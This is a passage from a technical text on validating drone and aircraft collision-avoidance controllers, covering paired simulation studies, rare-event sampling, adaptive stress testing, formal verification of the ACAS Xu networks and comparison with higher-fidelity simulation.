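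Standards bodies set requirements in terms of this ratio. According to *Estimating See and Be Seen Performance with an Airborne Visual Acquisition Model* (2023), the 2020 edition of ASTM's detect-and-avoid standard requires a near mid-air collision risk ratio of 0.30 when a drone meets a crewed aircraft that does not broadcast its position by ADS-B. To estimate how many collisions would remain, the paper recommends multiplying this requirement by the chance that a near mid-air collision is an actual collision when no avoidance system is used. This assumes that the system reduces near mid-air collisions and actual collisions by the same proportion. ASTM's work item *Revision of F3442-25 Standard Specification for Detect and Avoid System Performance Requirements* includes refining the risk ratios and explaining new probabilistic definitions, one of which is a stand-in for mid-air collisions.

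### Ten thousand encounters for a delivery drone

The study by Callari and colleagues at Amazon Prime Air is a good example of current practice. It tests two geometric maneuver rules with no learned component, but a tester could apply the same procedure to a neural network.

The researchers generated 10,000 encounters between a delivery drone and crewed aircraft. Paths for helicopters, fixed-wing aircraft and ultralights came from the Lincoln Laboratory uncorrelated models, and paths for hot-air balloons came from a model built for the purpose. The researchers rotated each path to a random heading and shifted it to bring the aircraft close to the drone. The simulated drone ran an exact model of the real drone's flight controller. Ten times a second, a statistical model of the drone's detection system supplied position estimates with realistic errors.

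When the software predicted a collision, the drone moved up to 30 m away from its planned path, flew parallel to the path and later returned to it. The drone kept its forward speed, so the two rules differed only in the direction they moved it. The position-based rule moved the drone away from the intruder's predicted position, and the plane-based rule moved it away from the plane containing the two flight directions.

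The researchers ran each encounter once without avoidance and once with the rule under test. They kept the intruder's path and the drone's mission the same, and used the same random detection errors for both rules. They also confirmed that the runs without avoidance gave identical collision counts for both rules.

| Result | Position-based rule | Plane-based rule |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions without avoidance | 980 | 980 |
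| Avoided | 947 | 955 |
| Unresolved | 33 | 25 |
| Induced | 48 | 9 |
| Total collisions with the rule | 81 | 34 |
| Risk ratio | 8.27% | 3.47% |
| Upper limit on the risk ratio | 9.94% | 4.62% |

Induced collisions account for most of the difference between the two rules. They make up 59 percent of the remaining collisions under the position-based rule and 26 percent under the plane-based rule. If the researchers had tested only the 980 encounters that were already on course for a collision, as in the Buffalo design, the collision rates would have been 3.4 and 2.6 percent, and the two rules would have looked almost equally good.

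Errors in estimated distance help explain how avoidance can cause a collision. The drone's sensors measure the direction to an intruder well but its distance poorly. For example, a helicopter might cross the drone's path at the same height, and the software might predict that it will be 10 m to the drone's right at the closest approach. The position-based rule then moves the drone left. If the helicopter is farther away than estimated, it may instead be 20 m to the left, and the drone moves into it. The plane-based rule would send the drone up or down, which is safe whichever side the helicopter is on.

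To calculate the upper limits, Callari and colleagues treat the remaining collisions as a Poisson count, the standard model for rare independent events, and hold the 980 baseline collisions fixed. If the plane-based rule produced 45.3 collisions on average, a count of 34 or fewer would occur 5 percent of the time. Dividing 45.3 by 980 gives the limit of 4.62 percent.

The researchers deliberately placed intruders near the drone, so 9.8 percent of encounters ended in a collision when the drone took no avoiding action. These percentages therefore do not measure the collision rate in service. They also cannot be compared with ASTM's 0.30, which applies to near mid-air collisions, because the Amazon study counts intrusions into a 7 m cylinder around the drone (or, for balloons, a sphere of 17.5 m radius). If an intruder flew straight through the drone's original position, moving 30 m in any direction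 would prevent a collision but still leave a near mid-air collision.

### Why the same encounters make a fair comparison

Comparing the two rules' collision totals would waste information, since most encounters had the same outcome under both. Of the encounters, 25 ended in a collision under both rules and 9,910 under neither. Only the other 65 are useful for judging which rule is better. Of these, 56 ended in a collision only under the position-based rule and 9 only under the plane-based rule.

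McNemar's exact test treats each of these 65 encounters as a coin toss, because if the rules were equally good, either would be equally likely to fail. For fixed-wing aircraft, the split was 11 to 1. A fair coin tossed 12 times has a 13 in 4,096 chance of landing on a chosen side at most once, and doubling that to allow for either side gives p = 0.006. The split was 27 to 5 for helicopters (p = 0.0001) and 18 to 3 for ultralights (p = 0.0015). Running three tests raises the chance of a false positive, so the researchers compared each p-value with 0.05/3, or 0.0167, and all three were below that threshold. For all aircraft together, the p-value was about two in a billion.

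Pairing is especially useful for a learned controller. A tester could run the Buffalo network and the fixed 30-degree left turn on the same random encounters and count those in which only one of them fails. The fixed turn might fail less often in some kinds of encounter even if the network fails less often overall.

### What the average hides

The overall risk ratios depend heavily on balloons, which appear in 13 percent of the encounters but account for 566 of the 980 baseline collisions. Both rules avoided all but one of those 566 collisions.

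| Intruder | Collisions without avoidance | Position-based rule: collisions (induced) | Risk ratio | Plane-based rule: collisions (induced) | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balloons | 566 | 1 (0) | 0.18% | 1 (0) | 0.18% |
| Helicopters | 234 | 38 (22) | 16.24% | 16 (5) | 6.84% |
| Fixed-wing aircraft | 118 | 22 (9) | 18.64% | 12 (1) | 10.17% |
| Ultralights | 62 | 20 (17) | 32.26% | 5 (3) | 8.06% |

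Excluding encounters with balloons leaves 414 baseline collisions. The position-based rule's risk ratio then rises from 8.3 to 19.3 percent, and the plane-based rule's from 3.5 to 8.0 percent. An operator whose drones never meet balloons should expect ratios closer to the higher figures.

Counting only the collisions that a system prevents can be misleading. The position-based rule avoided 59 of the 62 ultralight collisions (95 percent) but caused 17 new ones. That left 20 collisions, nearly a third as many as with no avoidance.

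Callari and colleagues did not weight the aircraft types by how common they are, and they recommend using the separate risk ratios for each type in other airspace. To combine these ratios, an operator should weight each by that type's share of the collisions that would happen without avoidance, which can differ greatly from its share of flights. If helicopters caused 90 percent of those collisions and ultralights 10 percent, the combined risk ratios would be 17.8 percent for the position-based rule and 7.0 percent for the plane-based rule. The separate ratios are less certain because they come from fewer collisions. For ultralights under the plane-based rule, the estimate is 8 percent but the upper limit is 17 percent.

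### When the ranking reverses

The plane-based rule no longer outperforms the position-based rule when the vertical room is halved to 15 m and the sideways room stays the same. Its risk ratio on the same encounters rises to 12.7 percent, compared with 8.8 percent for the other rule. Most aircraft in these encounters fly nearly level, so the plane containing both flight directions is nearly horizontal, and moving away from it means climbing or descending.

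The p-value of two in a billion shows only that luck in the draw of encounters is a very unlikely explanation for the difference in the 30 m experiment. To find out whether the ranking holds under other limits, a tester has to change those limits and run the encounters again. The obvious limits to vary are those an operator may change later, such as the permitted height band or the drone's top speed.

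The sensor could matter just as much. Callari and colleagues designed the plane-based rule for cameras, whose largest errors are in distance. They point out that Doppler radar usually measures distance accurately but has poor angular resolution. With radar, there would be less reason to prefer the plane-based rule, and only new simulations could show whether it still performed better.

### A learned controller against a hand-written rule

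*A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach for UAS Conflict-Avoidance Maneuvers with Flight-Path Recapture*, a July 2026 preprint, makes a similar comparison for a neural network. The network learned from encounters between two aircraft to keep a safe distance from the intruder and then return to the planned path. It performed about as well as a conventional rule that lengthens the flight path, with only minor differences in separation and efficiency. The comparison is useful because an engineer might choose that rule, but it is not evidence that learning made the aircraft safer.

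When collisions are rare, similar scores do not show that two controllers are equally safe. Suppose both are tested on the same 1,000 random encounters and each collides in a different 5. Both measured rates are 0.5 percent, but the 95 percent interval for the difference between the true rates runs from about −0.6 to +0.6 percentage points, so one controller could collide several times as often as the other.

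The preprint also reports that the network found a maneuver strategy that the conventional rule lacks unless a programmer adds it. Two systems that maneuver differently will probably fail in different encounters, even if they fail the same number of times. Listing the encounters in which only one system fails would show an engineer where the new strategy helps and where it introduces a new danger.

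## How can failures be found that a fixed test set misses?

A fixed list of encounters can reveal only the failures it contains, and a random sample seldom includes a rare one. Engineers can find others by making dangerous encounters more common in the test or by searching for failures directly. They can also prove that no encounter of a given kind ends in a collision.

### Importance sampling

Suppose that 1 percent of encounters are between slow drones meeting nearly head-on, and that a controller collides in 2 percent of those encounters and in no others. Its true collision rate is 1 in 5,000 encounters. A test of 10,000 random encounters would produce about two collisions, too few to estimate that rate well.

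*Importance sampling* draws the dangerous encounters more often and corrects for this afterward. If half of the 10,000 encounters are slow and nearly head-on, about 100 of them end in a collision. The tester multiplies each collision by a weight

w = p/q

where p is the probability of that kind of encounter in real traffic and q is its probability in the test. Here w is 0.01/0.5, or 1/50, so the 100 collisions count as two and the estimated rate is again 1 in 5,000. The estimate is much more precise, however, because it rests on 100 collisions. An unweighted test would need about 500,000 encounters to produce that many.

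The method can go wrong if the tester misjudges which encounters are dangerous. Suppose the test puts 99 percent of its encounters in the slow, nearly head-on group. All other encounters then have a weight of 0.99/0.01, or 99, and one unexpected collision among them would multiply the estimated collision rate by about 50. If the test left them out, it would miss any such collisions, and the results would not show the error.

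Katz and colleagues note that a good test distribution can be hard to choose. The *cross-entropy method* finds one by repeated adjustment. As *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) describes it, the tester picks an adjustable family of distributions and draws a batch of encounters from one of them. The tester keeps the encounters that came closest to failure, often the worst 1 to 20 percent, and weights each by p/q. The tester then refits the distribution to these weighted encounters and draws the next batch from it.

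For example, suppose a controller collides only when its sensor error exceeds four standard deviations in one direction. With normally distributed errors, that happens about once in 32,000 encounters. The tester uses a bell curve of fixed width, keeps the worst 10 percent of each batch, and moves the center of the curve to their weighted average. With large batches, the search goes like this:

| Round | Center of the curve | Errors kept | New center |
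|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Above 1.3 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 1.8 | Above 3.0 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 3.3 | Above 4.0 | 4.2 |

After three rounds, 59 percent of the encounters end in a collision. The tester then draws a final batch and uses the weights to estimate the true collision rate.

Collisions are extremely rare in the first round and make up only about 1 percent of the second, so the search depends on the safety margin to identify the encounters that came closest to collision. The margin can't guide the search toward an abrupt failure, where it doesn't shrink beforehand. If the controller also failed abruptly at errors below −4, the curve would move away from that region and the estimate would be about half the true collision rate.

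*A Survey of Algorithms* also describes *multilevel splitting*, which needs no adjustable curve and works better with many variables. It uses a series of ever-smaller separations and estimates the chance that an encounter that reaches one will also reach the next. If 10 percent of encounters reach the first separation, 10 percent of those reach the second, and so on through four separations, the chance of reaching the last is 1 in 10,000.

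The survey also suggests guiding tests of a learned controller by looking at where earlier, weaker versions failed. A neuroevolution run produces many such versions, and a tester could use their collisions to decide which encounters to sample more heavily when testing the final network.

All of these methods estimate a collision rate for a particular encounter model. None can show that the rate is zero.

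### Adaptive stress testing

To fix a controller, an engineer needs to see how it fails and which failures are likely enough to matter. A simulator can make almost any controller collide if the disturbances are large enough. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an oncoming car that swerves into the wrong lane at the last moment. The paper's method searches for the most likely sequence of events that ends in a failure.

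A reinforcement learning algorithm searches for failures by choosing the disturbances at each time step, such as a gust of wind, a sensor error or a turn by the intruder. It adjusts its choices to increase a total reward. Each step adds the logarithm of the probability of the chosen disturbance, so unlikely disturbances reduce the total more. A failure adds a fixed bonus, and an encounter that ends safely subtracts the miss distance, which directs the search toward closer passes.

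Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so among sequences that end in failure, the most likely one scores highest. Suppose a collision can result from a sensor error of four standard deviations in one step, or from errors of one standard deviation in four successive steps. If errors are independent and normally distributed, the second sequence is about 400 times as likely (e⁸/e² is 403). A tester who tried only extreme single errors would miss the second sequence.

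Lee and colleagues use *Monte Carlo tree search*, which builds a tree of the disturbance sequences tried so far. Each run follows a promising branch, adds a new disturbance at its end and finishes the encounter with random disturbances. The result updates the scores along that branch. Rarely tried branches get a bonus, which keeps the search from settling on a few branches too early.

The algorithm doesn't need access to the controller's internal workings. It can choose the seed for the simulator's random numbers at each step, and replaying the same seeds reproduces the failure exactly. This let Lee and colleagues test ACAS X, which they received as compiled software with a hidden internal state. They searched prototypes for the most likely near mid-air collisions in encounters of two and three aircraft and reported the results to the development team.

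Differential adaptive stress testing runs two systems side by side and looks for encounters in which only one fails. Lee and colleagues used it to compare ACAS X with TCAS. It could also compare the Buffalo network with the fixed 30-degree left turn, and would find encounters where the trained network fails but the fixed turn does not.

In *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems*, Moss, Lee and colleagues (2020) applied adaptive stress testing to software that predicts an airliner's trajectory. The method found more failures than the baseline methods did, and the failures it found were more likely to occur than theirs. However, a search that finds no failures may have stopped too soon. The method also does not measure how often a system fails, because it deliberately seeks out failures and does not correct for this.

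### Proofs about one decision and about a whole flight

*Formal verification* checks a whole set of encounters at once. For example, a verification tool can calculate limits on the network's output that hold for every approach angle between 90 and 91 degrees, under the assumptions the proof makes.

Much of this research uses networks trained on an early version of ACAS Xu, the system for unmanned aircraft, and checks one decision at a time. A typical property is that the network must command a turn if the intruder is straight ahead and approaching. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) still includes 186 such checks and allows just under two minutes for each. Some of the original checks took days, and some never finished. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) calculates upper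 and lower limits on the probability that a random input makes one of these networks violate a property.

ACAS Xu gives new advice every second, and a series of individually reasonable turns can still lead to a collision. *Closed-loop verification* therefore combines the network with a model of how the aircraft move.

In *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) divided the possible states into small regions. For each region, they calculated all the advice the network might give and everywhere the aircraft could be a second later. They made these sets slightly too large, so that they contained every real possibility and some impossible ones. If the sets never include a near mid-air collision, the system is safe under the assumed limits on turning and acceleration. If they do include one, the result is inconclusive,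 because that collision may be one of the impossible cases.

Julian and Kochenderfer proved two simplified systems safe in this way, one for vertical advice and one for horizontal. The method could also account for pilot delay and sensor error. When they loosened the limits on the aircraft's motion far enough, the guarantee no longer held. The horizontal proof covered only one speed for each aircraft, 200 ft/s for the ownship and 185 ft/s for the intruder.

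### The ACAS Xu networks

Julian and colleagues compressed the large ACAS Xu table into a neural network in 2018. In 1.5 million simulated encounters with sensor noise, the network did slightly better than the table, with a near mid-air collision probability of 1.27 in 10,000 compared with 1.55 in 10,000. Julian et al. attribute the improvement to the network's smoother transitions between grid points.

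That network took 50 times as long as the table to give each piece of advice, so Julian et al. split the job among 45 small networks, one for each combination of the previous advice and the time until the aircraft reach the same height. In 10 million encounters, the final set of networks again had a slightly lower near mid-air collision rate than an updated table. The researchers warned that simulations could not guarantee correct behavior in every state.

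In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) tried to prove that an early prototype with the same 45-network structure was safe. They made the problem as easy as they could for the networks by assuming perfect sensors, an ownship that followed all advice immediately, and an intruder that flew straight at a constant speed. Encounters began with the aircraft more than 60,760 ft (18.5 km) apart. An encounter was unsafe if the aircraft came within 500 ft horizontally at the same height.

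The proof worked backward from the collision:

1. Bak and Tran divided all possible collision states into 1,267,200 small groups, according to the aircraft's positions, speeds and headings, the previous advice, and whether the height difference was changing.
2. For each group, they calculated exactly where the aircraft could have been one second earlier.
3. They rounded those earlier states to a grid and ran the networks at each grid point. If the networks would have given different advice there, that state could not have led to the collision, so they discarded it.
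4. They repeated this second by second. If no earlier states remained, the group was safe. If they reached a state more than 60,760 ft out, they had found a complete path from a normal start to a collision.
5. They replayed each such path with the original networks and no rounding. If the collision disappeared, they made the grid finer and tried again.

Most encounters never bring the aircraft close together, and searching backward saves a lot of effort by skipping them. The search usually found a collision with the original networks in less than a minute.

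### A turn back into danger

In one of the unsafe encounters, an intruder flying at 1,100 ft/s approaches from behind an ownship flying at 114 ft/s. The ownship is already moving clear of the intruder's path. If both aircraft had flown straight, the intruder would have passed behind the ownship and to its right, about 4,260 ft away, according to the miss-distance formula applied to the published starting state.

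The networks commanded a right turn when the intruder was still 54,500 ft away. They kept the ownship turning right for almost a minute, through nearly 90 degrees, and brought it within 254 ft of the intruder. They induced this collision even though they had perfect information and the intruder never maneuvered.

Another failure coincided with the angle wraparound described earlier, here in the intruder's bearing, which jumps between −180 and 180 degrees when the intruder passes directly behind the ownship. In a 159-second encounter between a 111 ft/s ownship and a 390 ft/s intruder, the bearing crossed from −180 to 180 degrees in the 142nd second. The intruder had barely moved relative to the ownship's tail, but the advice switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn, and a near mid-air collision followed.

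Bak and Tran call the jump the likely cause, but they did not test this by retraining the networks without it. Crossing this boundary doesn't always change the advice. In the encounter where the intruder approached from behind, the bearing went from 179.7 to −178.7 degrees and the networks kept commanding the same weak right turn.

An engineer can check for this fault without simulating any flights by entering −180 and then 180 degrees with all other inputs unchanged. Both values describe the same angle, so the advice should be the same. Christensen and colleagues suspect that the jump between these values causes many of the errors in their horizontal networks. They suggest replacing each angle with its sine and cosine, which change smoothly across the boundary.

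### What random simulation found

Bak and Tran also tested the networks on random starting states drawn evenly from the full range of speeds and directions. They ran 1.5 million encounters 100 times with both aircraft at the same height, and did the same with a changing height difference.

| Result | Random simulation | Backward search |
|---|---|---|
| Same height: unsafe paths per 1.5 million runs | 17.07 on average | Does not apply |
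| Same height: slowest intruder in an unsafe encounter | 928 ft/s | 390 ft/s |
| Same height: fastest ownship in an unsafe encounter | 452 ft/s | 882 ft/s |
| Changing height: unsafe paths per 1.5 million runs | 0.07 on average | Does not apply |
| Changing height: fastest ownship in an unsafe encounter | 343 ft/s | 964 ft/s |

When both aircraft flew at the same height, a test of 1.5 million random encounters would almost certainly have shown that the networks could fail, but it would have given the wrong idea of where. All the failures found this way involved a fast intruder and a fairly slow ownship, so an engineer might have concluded that intruders below 900 ft/s were safe. When height varied, about 93 percent of such tests would have found no failures, because the aircraft must also reach the same height at the right moment.

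The failures at extreme speeds are rare, and the backward search doesn't estimate how rare. Random simulation is better suited to estimating their frequency. An engineer could combine the two methods by starting importance sampling from the unsafe encounters that the backward search finds.

### A proof for rounded inputs

Most of the failures involved a slow ownship that could not avoid a fast intruder. Bak and Tran therefore repeated the search with the ownship limited to speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 ft/s. They rounded positions to 250 ft, speeds to 50 ft/s and headings to 1.5 degrees. The search found no path to a collision, so the version with rounded inputs was provably safe under their assumptions. The proof covered 3.7 million cases and took 32 minutes on a server with 128 virtual processors.

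The proof does not cover the original networks, because it checks their advice only at the grid points and they may give different advice between them. This can matter for a controller like the Buffalo-style one in the earlier example. It changes speed at approach angles below 96.9 degrees and turns above that, but changing speed stops preventing a collision at about 96.7 degrees. At 96.8 degrees, the controller therefore changes speed and the drones collide. If the angle is first rounded to the nearest whole degree, it becomes 97, so the controller turns and the drones pass safely.

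A designer can close this gap by including the rounding step in the aircraft's software, so that the aircraft runs the same system the proof covers. Bak and Tran think this could appeal to certifiers, although it would make performance slightly worse.

Their proof also checks the separation only once per second. Two aircraft meeting head-on at 1,000 and 1,200 ft/s would cross the 1,000-ft width of the forbidden zone in less than half a second, so they could pass dangerously close between checks. Bak and Tran say known methods could extend the analysis to continuous time. This limitation does not affect the unsafe encounters they found, because in those the aircraft were too close at the moment of a check.

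The speed limit affected what the search found. When the ownship's speed was limited to between 950 and 1,000 ft/s, the search found a collision for the original networks at 964 ft/s.

The backward method can be fast. Julian and Kochenderfer's forward analysis of the simplified horizontal system took 227 processor-hours. Bak and Tran used the backward method to check larger networks at the same two fixed speeds in about a minute. But the forward proof gives a stronger guarantee, because it applies to networks without rounding and allows for imprecise turns.

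### How much the failures count against ACAS Xu

The networks in Bak and Tran's paper were an early prototype, so their failures do not show that the standardized ACAS Xu is unsafe. The paper doesn't report whether the original table would have failed in the same encounters. Replaying those encounters with the table would show whether compressing the table into networks introduced the fault.

The speeds are another reason for caution. Bak and Tran took their limits from the networks' training data, which included intruders at up to 1,200 ft/s. According to Christensen and colleagues, the ACAS X standards assume a maximum ground speed of 600 knots, or about 1,013 ft/s. The intruder that approached from behind was faster than this, at about 650 knots. The encounter in which the bearing jumped is harder to dismiss because both aircraft were well below that maximum, with the ownship at 66 knots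 and the intruder at 231.

A risk ratio also does not guarantee zero collisions. Bak and Tran acknowledge that simulation studies produce a risk score rather than a verdict of safe or unsafe, and that no system can always escape a faster intruder that maneuvers to hit it. But in their tests, the intruder flew straight and the sensors were perfect. A system with an excellent risk ratio can still steer a safe aircraft into danger in particular encounters. When it does so under such favorable conditions, the engineer has a specific fault to fix that the average would not have revealed.

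### Safety nets

Christensen and colleagues' August 2026 paper describes *safety nets*, which correct a network's errors from a stored table, so there is no need to prove that the network is right. In flight, the software rounds the current state to the nearest grid point and uses the correction stored there, or the network's advice if there is none.

The approach works especially well for the simplified horizontal system. Its networks give the right advice at 99.65 percent of grid points, and the networks and corrections together take 4.8 MB. The vertical system's networks are right at 97.8 percent of points, but the system needs 223 MB, nearly all of it for corrections, because its grid is much larger. Christensen and colleagues estimate that storing the corrections more efficiently would reduce this to about 20 MB. They compare these sizes with the at least 4 GB needed for an uncompressed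 table and the 512 MB of memory in a current flight computer.

The system is guaranteed to give the same advice as the table at every grid point, but this does not rule out a collision. In Julian et al.'s simulations, the ACAS Xu table itself allowed a near mid-air collision in about 1.5 of every 10,000 encounters, and a perfect copy would do the same. Rounding can also change the advice between grid points, where some earlier versions of the table interpolated.

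An earlier safety net used formal verification to compare the network with the table across 304,000 continuous regions, and stored the table's advice wherever verification could not confirm that the two agreed. This method checks the space between grid points, but the study covered only one speed for each aircraft. The 2026 horizontal system also fixes both speeds, at 200 ft/s. Christensen and colleagues estimate that the full ACAS Xu specification would need about 20,000 times as many grid points per network, so the 4.8 MB figure is little help in estimating the size of a production system.

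An engineer could also adapt Bak and Tran's backward search to a safety net, since a safety net rounds its inputs in flight. The safety net would establish that the system follows the table, and the search would look for encounters where following the table leads to a collision.

### Applying the methods to a small controller

A controller like Buffalo's is much easier to verify than ACAS Xu because it makes only one decision per encounter and its network can be very small. With approach angle as the only variable, an engineer could divide the range into 180 one-degree intervals and calculate limits on the network's output for each.

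Suppose the calculation shows that between 90 and 91 degrees the controller always turns left by at least 24 degrees. With the Buffalo drones' speed, a detection range of 8 m and a delay of 0.1 seconds, the drones are at least 5.6 m apart when they turn. In the idealized geometry, they then miss by at least 5.6 × sin 24°, or about 2.3 m, well above the 1.42 m threshold. This proves that every angle in the interval is safe, without estimating a slope. If the limits allow both a turn and a speed change, the engineer can divide the interval further or show that both maneuvers are safe.

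The number of boxes grows quickly with the number of variables. At 100 intervals per variable, three variables give a million boxes and five give 10 billion. Bak and Tran's successful proof handled about 1,900 cases per second. At that rate, a million boxes would take 9 minutes and 10 billion would take two months. An engineer can reduce the work by starting with large boxes and dividing only those that the calculation cannot prove safe.

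With five variables, random sampling is a better place to start. The Buffalo group's five-variable controller collided in 4 percent of unseen encounters, so 1,000 random encounters would produce about 40 failures. Importance sampling becomes worthwhile only after retraining has made failures rare. If the designers add the failures to the training set, they need new held-out encounters for the final test.

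Adaptive stress testing is useful when random errors occur throughout the flight. With three position errors at each of 10 sensor updates per second, a 20-second encounter contains 600 random numbers, far too many for a grid search. When only the starting state varies, the method adds little, because an ordinary optimizer can search the five numbers that define that state.

The Buffalo controller has no table of correct maneuvers for a safety net to use. Instead, the designers could run a separate optimizer for each box they cannot prove safe and store the maneuver it finds. They would still have to prove that this maneuver works throughout the box, and some boxes may have no permitted maneuver that works.

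## What must be checked in higher-fidelity simulation and in flight?

A simulated test can be no more accurate than its model of how the drones fly. In the 2019 study, Behjat and colleagues trained the controller and ran the 180-angle test on a simplified model that leaves out the drones' dynamics. The separation they plotted at each angle is the distance between two planned paths, which real drones would follow only approximately.

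### Planned paths and flown paths

Once the network has chosen a maneuver, the software turns it into a few timed waypoints and joins them with smooth curves, using a method called minimum snap that avoids abrupt changes in acceleration. The path model then calculates the smallest distance between the two drones' curves. On a real drone, a flight controller would steer along the curve by correcting errors in position and velocity. It can correct errors only after they appear, so the drone tends to lag behind a path that bends sharply.

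Both drones maneuver, so both can lag behind their planned paths. If two drones meet head-on and each is still 0.3 m short of its planned sideways position when they pass, they are about 0.6 m closer together than planned. With a detection range of 8 m, a full left turn by both drones gives a safety margin of 0.9 m in the idealized geometry, and this lag would use up two-thirds of it.

The drone's thrust also limits how quickly it can turn. In the study's turns, a drone keeps its forward speed and adds sideways speed, 9.6 m/s for a 30-degree turn. The simulated drone can produce thrust of eight times its weight. If it also has to hold its height, it can accelerate sideways at no more than √(8² − 1²), or 7.9, times gravity, so it needs 0.12 seconds to reach 9.6 m/s. The idealized geometry treats the turn as instant and gives a required detection range of 6.2 m head-on. Allowing for those 0.12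 seconds raises the range to 8.2 m, even if the drone could tilt by the necessary 83 degrees instantly.

The smooth curves are more realistic than an instant turn, but the drone may still be physically unable to follow some of them. Behjat and colleagues dealt with this problem separately.

### Screening out maneuvers that the drone cannot fly

The researchers trained two classifiers, one for turns and one for speed changes, to predict whether the flight controller could follow a maneuver. The training run discarded any maneuver a classifier rejected. Each classifier learned from 1,000 sample trajectories and used two inputs, the drone's initial speed and the size of the maneuver.

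Behjat and colleagues checked the classifiers by tenfold cross-validation, which trains on nine-tenths of the samples, tests on the rest, and repeats until every sample has been used for testing. The classifier for turns was wrong in 13.2 percent of cases and the one for speed changes in 13.9 percent.

If a classifier rejects a maneuver that the drone could fly, the controller loses a useful option, but if it accepts one that the drone cannot fly, the path model calculates a separation for a flight that would never happen. The paper gives only total error rates, so the share of dangerous errors, in which the classifier accepts an unflyable maneuver, is unknown.

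The errors may also be more common among the maneuvers the trained network uses. The search rewards short detection ranges, which favors sharp maneuvers. If a classifier wrongly accepts some very sharp turns, the search is likely to find and keep them. One such error could affect many encounters if the network makes nearly the same turn at every large approach angle.

Neither classifier takes the time available for the maneuver as an input, but moving 1 m aside in 0.2 seconds takes 100 times the acceleration needed to do it in 2 seconds. The most direct check is to run the finished network's maneuvers in a simulation that includes the drone's dynamics and its flight controller.

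### The two runs with full dynamics

Behjat and colleagues show such runs at two approach angles, 10 and 180 degrees, and call them a successful validation. They plot the original and modified paths but do not state how much separation the drones lost compared with the plan.

The higher-fidelity runs cover only a shallow crossing and an exact head-on meeting. Both were in the training set, so the study reports no higher-fidelity results for angles outside it. The runs also omit the angles in between, including those where the better maneuver switches from a speed change to a turn.

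The researchers attribute the short training time partly to leaving out the dynamics. Saving computing time is a weaker reason to leave them out of the final test, which needs only one run per angle. Even if each run took a minute, all 180 would take three hours.

### Running the same encounters in both simulators

A better procedure is to run the same encounters in the path model and the higher-fidelity simulator and compare the minimum separations. The difference, called the *loss*, is how much closer the drones come when the simulation includes their dynamics. An encounter is reasonably safe if its margin in the path model is greater than the largest plausible loss.

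A tester can estimate that largest loss from a random sample. If the tester draws 59 encounters at random, the chance that none of them is among the 5 percent with the greatest losses is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5 percent. The tester can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the largest loss in the sample is at least as great as the loss in 95 percent of all encounters. Making the same claim about 99 percent of encounters takes 299 runs.

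Suppose the largest loss in 299 runs is 0.5 m. An encounter with a path-model margin of 0.9 m would still have 0.4 m left after a loss that large, but one with a margin of 0.3 m needs its own higher-fidelity run. The tester should also examine losses separately for turns and speed changes, and for shallow and near-head-on encounters, because a single limit could be too strict for one group and too lenient for another.

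A tester can run all the encounters if there are only 180 angles. If there are 10,000 encounters that vary in several ways, the tester should start with those that have the lowest margins, because a small loss of margin is enough to turn them into collisions. The tester also needs to run a random sample, because a maneuver that the drone cannot fly may still have a large margin in the path model.

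The tester should also run encounters on both sides of every point where the controller switches maneuvers. In the Buffalo path model, both drones maneuver at the same moment, using exact positions. Real drones have separate sensors with separate errors, so near a switching point one drone might turn while the other changes speed. At 97 degrees, with a detection range of 8 m, the idealized miss distance is 2.8 m if both drones make full left turns. If the drone that has the other on its right turns left, and the other speeds up by 5 m/s, they pass 0.4 m apart.

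### The effect of an extra tenth of a second

Behjat and colleagues fixed the reaction time at 0.1 seconds, which they considered the smallest practical value. A real system can easily take longer. *Learning-Based Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance for a UAV Using Only Three Range Sensors* (Ranjbar Divkoti and Aguiar, 2026) describes a small drone that receives a command from a computer every 0.1 seconds. If an obstacle comes into range just after one command, the drone may have to wait almost 0.1 seconds for the next.

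The distance lost to a delay is the closing speed multiplied by the delay. The table shows the effect of an extra 0.1 seconds of delay on two drones that detect each other at 8 m and both make a full left turn, again in the idealized geometry.

| Approach angle | Range lost in an extra 0.1 s | Miss distance, 0.1 s reaction | Miss distance, 0.2 s reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 degrees | 0.3 m | 3.9 m | 3.7 m |
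| 90 degrees | 2.4 m | 2.8 m | 1.6 m |
| 180 degrees | 3.3 m | 2.3 m | 0.7 m |

The extra delay turns safe passes into collisions at every whole-degree encounter angle from 102 to 180 degrees. A longer detection range would prevent these collisions, but the range needed for a head-on encounter rises from 6.2 to 9.5 m.

A controller trained to need as little warning as possible is especially sensitive to delay, because an operator may choose a sensor that only just meets the requirement. The 10-degree run could not have revealed this, because drones approaching at such a shallow angle lose little range during a delay. The test should vary the delay at large approach angles and give the two drones different delays.

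### Correcting many cheap runs with a few expensive ones

A tester will usually have far more results from lower-fidelity simulation than from higher-fidelity simulation or flight. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) presents SureSim, a method for combining a large number of simulations with a small number of real trials. The paper uses it to test robot arms, but the same calculation can combine results from a path model and a higher-fidelity simulator, or from a simulator and real flights.

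The tester runs all the encounters in the cheap simulator and a random selection of them in the expensive one as well. The estimate is

estimate = average of the cheap results + average of (expensive result − cheap result) over the pairs

The first average is precise but may be biased. The second measures the bias.

Suppose the path model has a collision rate of 1.0 percent over 10,000 runs. In 200 paired encounters, the higher-fidelity simulator produces 5 collisions (2.5 percent) and the path model produces 2 (1.0 percent). Adding the difference of 1.5 percentage points to the rate from the 10,000 runs gives a corrected estimate of 2.5 percent.

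Here the higher-fidelity runs alone would have given the same figure, because the path model's collision rate in the pairs happened to match its overall rate. If the path model had produced 4 collisions in the pairs, that would suggest the random selection contained unusually many dangerous encounters. The correction would then be 0.5 points and the estimate 1.5 percent.

The method works best when the two simulators give the same outcomes for individual encounters. The 200 higher-fidelity runs alone give a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points. Adding the path model lowers this to about 0.9 if both of its collisions are among the higher-fidelity simulator's five, but raises it to 1.3 if the two simulators produce collisions in entirely different encounters, in which case the tester would do better to ignore the path model.

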